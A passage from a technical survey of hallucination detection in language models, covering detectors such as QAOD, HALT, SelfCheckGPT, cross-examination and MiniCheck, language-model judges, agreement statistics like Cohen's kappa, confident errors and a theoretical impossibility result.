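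Trained detectors get better results, but someone has to collect answers and decide which are correct, and the detector learns any mistakes in those labels. It also learns patterns specific to one model. Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on token probabilities from a Llama model, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when they applied it to a Qwen model, not far above the 0.507 of weighted guessing. Training a new detector took only minutes on one graphics card, so developers with labelled data can fix this fairly easily. Performance drops similarly on unfamiliar subjects, which is harder to fix because a developer may not know what users will ask.

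### Newer detectors

Recent work mostly tries to match or beat repeated sampling with a single pass. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, argue that earlier internal-state detectors learn too much about the topic of a question. Their detector, QAOD, takes the hidden states at the end of the question and of the answer, and subtracts the part of the answer's state that points in the same direction as the question's:

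remainder = h_A − ((h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²) × h_Q.

If the question's state is (1, 0) and the answer's is (3, 2), the remainder is (0, 2). QAOD selects the most informative layers and numbers, then trains a small network on them. One version uses only the remainder, and the other also uses the question's state. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for the second version and some older methods. SINdex, the sampling method in the table, compares ten answers. P(False) is the counterpart of P(True).

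| Model | Perplexity | SINdex | P(False) | SAPLMA | QAOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.522 | 0.689 | 0.651 | 0.843 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.855 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.545 | 0.683 | 0.809 | 0.867 | 0.918 |

Perplexity performs close to chance for three of the four models, so plain token probability looks like a poor choice here. QAOD scores highest for every model, on this dataset and the other three, and uses less than 2% of the computation needed to generate the answer. These results come from a single random seed, with training and test questions from the same datasets. This version of QAOD also takes the question as input, so some of its success may come from detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers. SINdex did better on biomedical questions than on trivia for the three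 larger models, reaching 0.805 for Qwen3-14B, so its low trivia scores don't show that sampling has stopped working on newer models.

Shapiro and colleagues return to token probabilities with HALT, which keeps them in order. HALT takes the top 20 probabilities at every position, adds five measures such as the entropy among the alternatives, and passes the sequence to a small recurrent network. It can therefore respond to a short burst of uncertainty that an average would hide. On a collection of ten types of task, HALT had a macro-F1 of 0.670, compared with 0.430 for the best classifier given only summary statistics. Results ranged from 0.769 on world knowledge to 0.477 on code.

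Most of those responses came from other sources, and Llama only computed the probability of each token in them. HALT was therefore measuring how improbable a text was under Llama rather than Llama's uncertainty while generating it. This can be useful for checking text from a model whose probabilities are unavailable, but it is a slightly different task. Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated itself, and compared its AUROC with figures for other methods taken from another paper.

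| Method | Conversational questions (CoQA) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | News summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| EigenScore | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

SelfCheckGPT performs much better than HALT on one set of questions and much worse on another. Semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance at ranking errors in summaries. The figures come from two papers, so small differences in set-up may explain part of this variation, but the results vary too much to identify a single best method.

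Li and colleagues respond to this unevenness by combining several scores. They first collect questions that the model answers correctly and record the scores for these. For a new question, they compute for each score

p = (1 + number of recorded scores at least as high) / (1 + number of recorded questions).

If four of 99 recorded questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p means that the score would be unusual for a question the model gets right. Using four scores gives four chances of a false alarm, so the limits are stricter than for a single test. To keep false alarms below 10%, the system flags the question only if the smallest p-value is about 0.012 or less, or the two smallest are about 0.024 or less, and so on.

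The method has a mathematical bound on the rate of false alarms, which few other detectors offer. The bound assumes that new questions resemble the recorded ones, and it doesn't limit how many errors the system misses. Li and colleagues report steadier results across four models and two datasets than with individual scores. They counted a question as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference answer, so the results also depend on this rather rough test of correctness.

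None of these three studies tests a leading commercial model. For such models, the practical options are mostly asking the same question several times, asking the model how confident it is, and using whatever token probabilities the provider returns.

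## Using a language model as the judge

Anyone who can use a chatbot can set up a language-model judge, because the instructions are in ordinary English.

Judges handle paraphrase well. A capable model will usually treat "moved to Paris" in a source and "settled in the French capital" in a summary as equivalent, even though the phrases share no important words. Judges also need no training for the task. *MiniCheck* compared general-purpose models, given only a short prompt, with specialised checkers on ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore, the leading specialised checker until then, which had been trained on 4.7 million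 examples.

A judge can also give reasons and mark the words it classes as wrong, which saves an editor time. However, Qi and colleagues cite research in which a model's step-by-step reasoning conveyed unwarranted confidence and made its errors harder for uncertainty methods to detect.

### What goes in and what comes out

*MiniCheck* gives general-purpose models an instruction, a document and a claim. The model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the claim is consistent with the document, which means that the document substantiates all the information in the claim. The table uses invented outputs to show how variations on this prompt might work for the false claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911". The document is the earlier passage about her life, which dates the prize to 1903.

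| The prompt contains | A good output |
|---|---|
| Claim, passage, request for yes or no | No |
| The same, plus a request for a reason | No. The passage dates the prize to 1903. |
| The same, plus a request to mark the error | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in **1911** |
| Claim only, request for yes or no | No |

In the last row the judge has no passage, so the output depends on what the model learned about Curie in training.

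A judge can also score a longer answer claim by claim. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, defines the judge's hallucination score as the share of claims that lack support. The passage supports only one of the three claims in the earlier Curie summary, so the score is 0.67. If general knowledge also counts as support, the chemistry claim is supported and the score falls to 0.33. *HalluScan*'s formula counts claims that the context supports, but its prompt instructs the judge to assess claims against both the context and general knowledge. A judge that follows such a prompt may therefore mix faithfulness with factuality, and readers can't tell from the score which one it measures.

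Developers also can't use yes-or-no verdicts to rank answers from most to least suspect. Qi and colleagues distinguish judges that output a verdict as text from those whose verdict comes from internal quantities such as token probabilities. A developer with access to these probabilities can use the probability of "yes" as the score, as in P(True).

### Judging from memory

A language model that judges without a source requires the fewest resources, but it can perform poorly. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues tested the simplest version in 2023 by asking ChatGPT whether it was sure of answers it had just given to TriviaQA questions. The method flagged only 17.9% of the wrong answers, although about 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

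In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) proposed cross-examination as a better way to use a model's memory. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. The examiner, which can be the same model with a different prompt, writes questions that might expose a contradiction. The examinee answers them, and the examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner must then judge the claim "correct" or "incorrect".

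In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim. (A more lenient judge might have called it half right.)

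ChatGPT examined each of its own TriviaQA answers three times, and a majority vote decided whether to reject the answer. This caught 80.8% of the wrong answers, and 84.5% of the rejected answers were wrong. The method works much better than simply asking the model "Are you sure?", but each examination takes six or seven questions on average. Between 9% and 15% of examinations reached no clear conclusion and were counted as rejections.

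Voting across three examinations seems to matter more than the follow-up questions, which Cohen and colleagues credit with much of the method's success. When GPT-3 examined its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its F1 was 78.0 with three examinations and 68.5 with one. Without follow-up questions it was 68.3. The follow-ups may have helped mainly by making the three examinations differ, since voting adds nothing when they all agree.

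Cross-examination fails when the examinee's wrong answers are consistent with its original false claim. For example, one model generated the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices (the correct number is six), then gave the same wrong number when asked how many it has. Cohen and colleagues reviewed 96 examinations by hand and found consistent wrong answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim.

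Another method, *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), looks for disagreement by changing the question and the model. One model rephrases the original question ten times and answers each version. A second model, the verifier, answers the original question and the rephrased ones. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, and the basic score is the share of new pairs that differ in meaning from the original.

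For example, ChatGPT answered three times that 3691 is not prime, and gave false factors each time. Sampling the same question again would have made this answer look reliable. But when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, ChatGPT correctly answered yes. The verifier also gave the right answer.

The verifier's contribution varied a lot. The table gives AUROCs for answers by GPT-3.5, with Guanaco-33B, a small open model, as the verifier.

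| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrased questions, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Original and rephrased questions, verifier | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased questions, both models | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The questions in a third set were about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Every answer in this test was wrong. Rephrasing alone caught 97.0% of them. The verifier alone caught 45.6%, because it often gave no answer, citing a lack of information. Adding the verifier, a second model, to rephrasing lowered the detection rate to 85.6%.

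Zhang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.994 for rephrasing on questions about prime numbers. However, the correct answer was always yes and the planted wrong answer was always no, so a program that flagged every "no" would have scored a perfect 1.

### Small models trained to judge

Checking many claims with a large model is expensive. *MiniCheck* points out that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. It proposes using a model with 770 million parameters that only checks facts against documents.

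Much of the training data is synthetic. The method starts with a real claim, such as one that more than 5,000 people were staying at Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply the fact only when combined. For the capacity, it might write that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that renovations doubled this. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives a supported example. Leaving out one sentence, such as the one about the renovations, gives a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. Matching words won't separate the two documents, so the small model has to learn to combine information.

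A second method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, the system deletes sentences from the passage one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset.

The resulting model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the human-labelled test, almost the same as GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. But accuracy varied widely between datasets, with both models scoring above 86% on one and only about 59% on another, which contains answers to questions written by experts. Unlike a general-purpose judge, the small model also can't explain its verdicts or mark which words are wrong.

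A small model trained as a judge can score close to later general-purpose models. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) gives scores on 11 datasets for a MiniCheck model and several newer judges. The simple averages are 85.8 for MiniCheck, 83.7 for GPT-4o and 87.0 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model not trained for this task, averaged only 61.2. These figures suggest that a developer who needs a small judge should use one trained for the task.

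Trained judges may need further training for specialised subjects. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims. On FinDVer, a test of claims about financial documents, the model's F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.5, mostly because recall rose from 45.6% to 58.4%. The retrained model still missed about two in five of the cases it should have caught.

*PremiseCheck* (2026), a harder test, looks for factual errors in peer reviews of research papers. Only 308 of its 6,466 review comments contained one. The system splits each comment into premises and checks them separately. Its AUROC was 0.63 with its own verifier and 0.54, close to guessing, with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

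One way to recover the explanations is to train a small model to write them. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a model with one billion parameters to produce its reasoning before its verdict. The training examples come from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the human label. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21% of the labels, so this filter probably removed many of the hardest cases and some mislabelled ones.

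### Agreement with people

The simplest test of a judge is how often it agrees with a person. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 492 summary sentences, each marked as faithful or unfaithful to its source, with a further label for unclear fragments. Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, disagreed with the human labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

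*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined claims from search tools that write their own answers. Several judges agreed with one human annotator on between 80.4% and 90.2% of 102 claims. Two human annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so the best judges agreed with a person about as often as another person did. Short trivia answers are easier to judge. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched the majority of five people on 99 of 100 such answers.

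Raw agreement can be misleading when most items have the same label. If 94% of claims are supported, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 94% of the time without detecting a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals expected agreement, and negative when it is below that.

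*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. In the study, people and two judges decided whether each of 130 short descriptions of a coding model's goals, extracted from its internal states, was faithful. These texts are unusual, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary claims.

| | Human: yes | Human: no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: yes | 119 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: no | 3 | 6 |
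| GPT-5: yes | 121 | 7 |
| GPT-5: no | 1 | 1 |

Claude agreed with the human label on 125 of the 130 items, or 96.2%, and GPT-5 on 122, or 93.8%. The judges look almost equally good. But the humans said yes to 122 items and GPT-5 to 128, so the agreement expected by chance is

(122/130 × 128/130) + (8/130 × 2/130) = 0.925.

GPT-5's kappa is therefore (0.9385 − 0.9250) / (1 − 0.9250), or 0.18, while Claude's is 0.69. GPT-5 rejected only one of the eight descriptions that people had rejected. A program that always answered yes would have had the same raw agreement as GPT-5 and a kappa of 0.

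With only eight rejected items, the kappas are uncertain. If GPT-5 had caught two more of them, its kappa would have been 0.48. A validation sample needs many errors as well as many items. The search audit used a better balanced sample, with claims chosen so that one judge's verdicts were half supported and half unsupported. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, so agreement of 80% to 90% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

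Most of these checks use no more than a few hundred items, often with one human label each. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) is much larger, with 54 judges, 1,994 samples and three expert annotators per sample. All its annotators were in North America, which the paper describes as a possible source of bias.

### Bias, prompts and circular checks

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. If this preference extends to factual checks, a model used as a judge will miss more errors in its own answers than in those of other models.

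The cross-examination results provide a rough test of self-preference. ChatGPT examined its own claims and those of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on the same four sets of questions. It caught between 76% and 84% of its own errors and between 74% and 77% of LLaMA's, and it did slightly better on its own errors in every set. This doesn't rule out self-preference, since the two models made different mistakes and LLaMA may have given less useful answers to the examiner's questions. But the results suggest that a demanding procedure can keep the problem small. A judge's preference for its own style should also matter less when it has to compare a specific claim with a specific document.

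Sensitivity to the prompt is harder to avoid. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) repeatedly adjusted the prompt for a DeepSeek judge to match human faithfulness scores on 540 texts, then tested it on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's agreement with the human scores fell from 0.555 on the original texts to 0.350 on the new ones, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than near misses. Another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt. A prompt can therefore fit the examples used to tune it too closely, just as a trained model can, so anyone who tunes a prompt should report results on texts not used in the tuning.

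A judge's verdicts also depend on the criteria in its prompt. In the search audit, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator considered supported. According to the audit, the model applied "overstated", one of the categories in its instructions, more strictly than the annotator did. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how strict the user wanted the judge to be. The order of the claims and the length of an answer can also influence a judge, so *HalluScan* shuffles the claims and gives explicit criteria for each rating.

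The objection that applies most directly to judges without a source is "circular verification", Qi and colleagues' term for systems that ask a model to generate the facts for checking a text, so that one hallucination may confirm another. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for Curie's physics prize. If it writes "1911" in an answer and then generates "1911" as evidence, the answer will pass. A separate judge helps only if it knows the right year.

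The most direct remedy is to supply evidence from outside the model, such as the user's document or search results. The judge can then compare the claim with that text instead of recalling the answer. If the evidence comes from a search, the result depends on the quality of that search. The judge may also still rely on memory. For example, it may reject a summary that faithfully copies the wrong album title "1988" from its source. The prompt has to tell the judge to use only the supplied text, and someone should test whether it does.

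Using a model from a different family can also help, because it may not make the same errors. But the second model has to be accurate on the subject. In the *SAC3* experiments, the same verifier improved detection on one set of questions, did worse than rephrasing the question on another, and often refused to answer on a third.

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one model. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Models trained on much the same web pages are unlikely to make independent errors, so the real gain will usually be smaller.

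The voting rule also matters, especially when errors are rare. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Claude rejected nine of the 130 descriptions and GPT-5 rejected two, with only one in common. A panel of the two models would have rejected one description if rejection required both votes, and ten if it required only one. People had rejected eight. The one-vote rule would have caught at least six of those, with a few false alarms, and is probably the better choice if a person reviews whatever the panel flags.

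## Can a detector catch confident errors?

Uncertainty methods rely on the assumption that a model will often change a wrong answer when asked the same question again. Researchers who prefer to check claims against evidence object that a model can assign high probability to a false answer and repeat it every time. Both kinds of error exist, so the dispute is largely about how common each is.

### Three kinds of error

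Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Unlike this varying guess, a falsehood learned from the training data may appear in every sample, for example if enough web pages repeat a misquotation.

Other errors were once true, like the claim that Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon. A model whose training data end before her win in July 2019 will probably repeat that claim as consistently as a true one.

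| Method | Varying guess | Learned falsehood | Changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Yes | No | No |
| Reading hidden states | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Asking a second model | Often | If it hasn't learned the same falsehood | If its training data are newer |
| Checking evidence | If a source covers the claim | If the source doesn't repeat the falsehood | If the source is up to date |

Changed facts are the hardest case for methods that examine only the model. A model trained before July 2019 contains nothing that could distinguish its outdated answer about Halep's titles from facts that are still true, so even a detector that read its hidden states perfectly would accept the old answer. Benchmarks such as FreshQA and RealTimeQA test models on recent facts, and Qi and colleagues report that larger models don't necessarily do better on such tests. A search can find a newer source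 that shows the change, but it may also return an old page.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy isn't meant to catch errors that a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues say it also doesn't cover systematic failures of reasoning or false statements that training rewarded, and that it doesn't guarantee factuality.

The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless counted every wrong answer, including the kinds they exclude. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a simple classifier trained on hidden states. The classifier could in principle also detect errors that a model repeats each time it answers, so they infer from its lower score that errors that vary between answers are a main category of error. This is weak evidence, because the classifier may have been poor. In a later comparison by Kang and colleagues,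 a better-trained classifier beat semantic entropy on short answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeat the same error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on trivia and school science questions. For each question, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most likely token, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so these make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

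The low temperature probably inflates the count of self-consistent errors. Suppose a model has two possible one-word answers and gives the wrong one with a probability of 0.8. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will be wrong in about 3.5% of cases. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 will be wrong in about 40% of cases. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary under ordinary sampling. But the temperature was the same for every model, so it doesn't obviously explain why larger models make no fewer of these errors.

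Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied cases where a model is confidently wrong about something it can answer correctly. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put unrelated text in front of each one. In one version of this text, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob only needs to pass a test. With the added text, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

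Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers, using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the "certain" side. For the base Mistral model, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5, which is not very high. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

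The two introductions produced sets of high-certainty errors that overlapped well above chance, so these errors weren't just noise. For the instruction-trained Mistral on trivia, 36% of the questions in either set were in both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. The problem persisted in a 27-billion-parameter model.

The 10% to 40% figure is a share of errors, not of answers, and it covers only questions that the model gets right when asked plainly. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out falsehoods the model had learned. The errors they studied should be fairly easy to expose, since removing the story about the child brings back the right answer. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly won't remove the story, but a detector that rewrites the whole prompt might.

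Learned falsehoods may be harder to correct. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes wrong answers with unusually high belief scores that persist even when the model receives contrary evidence. If so, giving the model a search result may not correct its mistake, and a separate verifier is the safer choice.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate, but it can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked a model when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It wrongly answered "during the summer", and a detector gave the answer a high hallucination score. When the model reasoned in steps, it reached the same wrong answer, but the score was only average.

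They also tested multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the detector. The table shows two models, one of which (the DeepSeek model) was trained specifically to reason. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. Each cell gives the result for a direct answer, then for an answer after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC |
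|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning hides the cues, since a model gives a high probability to whatever answer its reasoning has already reached. But reasoning also corrects many of the easy mistakes, and the ones that remain may have been the most confident all along. Llama's errors on ARC-Challenge fell from about 111 to about 27, so the AUROC with reasoning also rests on very few errors. Separating the two explanations would require comparing scores only on questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning, such as the example about the Earth.

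The larger experiment combined three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets, two ways of labelling answers and eight detectors. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. It would fall in about half if there were no effect, so the overall effect looks modest, although the count doesn't measure the size of each fall.

Asking the model to assess itself was among the methods that degraded most. When asked about Walter Matthau's first film, a model added a phrase about "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" to a wrong answer, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Resampling still found some disagreement, as the correct film appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one run and 1 of 20 in another.

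Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support their claim that agreement methods are the most robust and methods based on internal signals are less so. EigenScore, which they class as an agreement method, got worse in 48 of 96 combinations, and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT got worse in 56. A score based on attention, an internal signal, got worse in only 41.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. They scored the same answers from hidden states with and without the reasoning text, and found that including the reasoning sometimes made detection worse. To address this, they added small random changes to the hidden state where the reasoning ends, let the model finish its answer, and checked whether the answer changed. They then trained a small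 network to place the states of agreeing answers close together and those of disagreeing answers far apart.

This still relies on wrong answers being unstable. Zhang and colleagues prove that a detector trained on these states can achieve

error rate ≤ C × (1 − η) + e,

where C is a constant, η is the chance that the network places an agreeing answer closer than a disagreeing one, and e is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve by knowing only how stable each answer is. Training can improve η. It can't reduce e, which stays high if many wrong answers survive the changes.

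Even so, the method's detection score was 86.64% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One might have expected it to do badly on such questions. Perhaps disturbing the hidden state brings out alternatives that ordinary sampling misses.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

If a model can be wrong with complete consistency, is reliable detection possible at all? *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) answers this question mathematically for an idealised detector.

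The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidate worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. It can look up whether a statement is true in any candidate world, but it isn't told which world is real. It then receives statements that are true in the real world, one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also test whether the model can produce a given statement. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, which here means that the model can produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

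The first theorem is that such a detector exists only if one can work out which world is real from the true statements. Gold (1967) and Angluin (1980) had already shown, in research on language learning, that this is impossible for most collections of candidate worlds.

For example, suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one candidate world, every statement is true. For each number n, there is another candidate world where only statements 1 through n are true. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where everything is true.

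Suppose an opponent shows the detector statements 1 to 5 over and over. These may be the only true ones, so the detector must eventually guess "hallucinates". The opponent then adds statement 6 and repeats all six until the detector makes the same guess again, then adds statement 7, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model doesn't hallucinate, yet the detector keeps guessing that it does.

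The second theorem is that a detector can succeed for every list of candidate worlds if it also receives false statements labelled as false. It does so by guessing "doesn't hallucinate" until it receives a false statement that the model can produce, then switching permanently to "hallucinates". If only the first five statements are true, statement 6 will eventually appear with a "false" label, but no such label ever appears if all the statements are true.

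(The illustration that Karbasi and colleagues use is wrong, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. Their candidate worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, and they state that no detector exists for this collection. But the smallest number in each world identifies it, so a detector can assume that the smallest number it has seen so far is the right one, and eventually it will be.)

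The theorem has little bearing on practical detectors. It concerns a model's entire output, so one false statement among billions counts as failure, while a practical detector only has to judge a single answer. It also leaves out prompts and requires eventual certainty. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 falls far short of that standard but can still be useful.

The difficulty also arises only when one candidate world contains all the truths of another and more. Many factual questions aren't like this. If Marie Curie's physics prize has only one date, a world where "1903" is true can't contain all the truths of a world where "1911" is true. When no candidate world contains another, true statements are enough to rule out the wrong ones, so a reader can use an encyclopedia to refute a wrong date even though it doesn't list the false ones.

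The positive result is idealised too. It requires every statement to be labelled correctly eventually, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs in practice and whether it can tolerate labelling errors. Neither theorem covers confidence. The detector has information about whether the model can produce a statement, but not about the statement's probability or the model's hidden states, so the theorems don't settle the dispute about uncertainty methods.

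### Hidden states and second models

One defense of uncertainty methods is that a model's hidden states may contain information that its answers don't. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA. With five samples per question, mean semantic entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), and its AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers trained on hidden states scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

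Tan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison but treated repeated and varying errors separately. They tested four models on two datasets, and the table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
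| Classifier on hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost entirely because Tan and colleagues selected errors for which every sample agreed. The entropy is therefore 0 or close to it, and no correct answer can score much lower. The results for the other methods are more informative. Token probability is barely better than guessing, while the classifier keeps much of its accuracy, but its scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

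Adding a second model helps because the two models seldom make the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a classifier scores each model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores.

The size of the second model matters a lot. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the AUROC on repeated errors was 0.825 using the model's own hidden states. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave the original model no weight, which makes the method closer to a judge than to a measure of the original model's uncertainty. Developers of the leading models don't have a much larger model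 to add, so their gains would probably be smaller.

### Searching only when the score is high

Evidence is the most direct answer to both learned falsehoods and changed facts, but checking every claim is slow and the search can fail.

One compromise is to give every answer an uncertainty score that takes little compute, and search only when the score is high. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a system that does this, using entropy as the score. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, but the two groups overlapped. The paper acknowledges that a popular but incorrect quotation can have low entropy, so the system skips the search. It suggests adding other verifiers for such cases.

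The weakness is easy to quantify, because the search can only correct errors that reach it:

share of errors caught = share sent to the search × share of those that the search catches.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 70 vary and 30 repeat. The low-compute score sends 90% of the varying errors to the search but only 10% of the repeated ones, or 66 in all. If the search catches 90% of these, the system catches about 59 errors. Searching for all 100 would have caught 90. Better search results can't close most of that gap, since 27 of the repeated errors never reach the search.

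A system could reduce the loss by always looking up facts that change often, such as prices or who holds an office. It could also run searches to check a small random sample of the low-scoring answers. This wouldn't catch many more errors, but it would let the developer estimate how many are getting through.

### Counting confident errors

None of these studies shows how common confident errors are in the leading models of 2026. TruthfulQA overstates how common they are because its questions invite misconceptions. Simhi and colleagues excluded learned falsehoods. Tan and colleagues counted errors only for models of up to 72 billion parameters, the largest of which dates from 2024.

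A better experiment would start with about 10,000 factual questions drawn at random from those people ask. Each model would answer every question 20 times at its normal settings, and again after several rewordings. People with access to sources from known dates would check each model's most common answer to each question and record whether a wrong answer used to be true. This would separate errors that vary, errors that persist through every rewording, and errors caused by facts that have changed.

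The sample has to be large because good models make few mistakes. If 5% of the common answers are wrong, 10,000 questions produce 500 errors. If 30% of those persist, the margin of error on that share is about 4 percentage points. The experiment needs only the text of the answers, so outside researchers could run it on commercial models. Testing whether hidden states reveal the persistent errors would need the developers' help.

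If only 5% of errors persist, a detector that searches only when an uncertainty score is high would miss very few of them. If half persist, the same detector would miss close to half of all errors, and developers would have a strong reason to make it search more often.

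## Do detector scores carry over to new data?

In Kang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia answers from a small Llama model. A developer who wants to check long answers about tax from a different model can't tell from most published scores whether to expect a similar AUROC, because those scores come from a few datasets of short questions.

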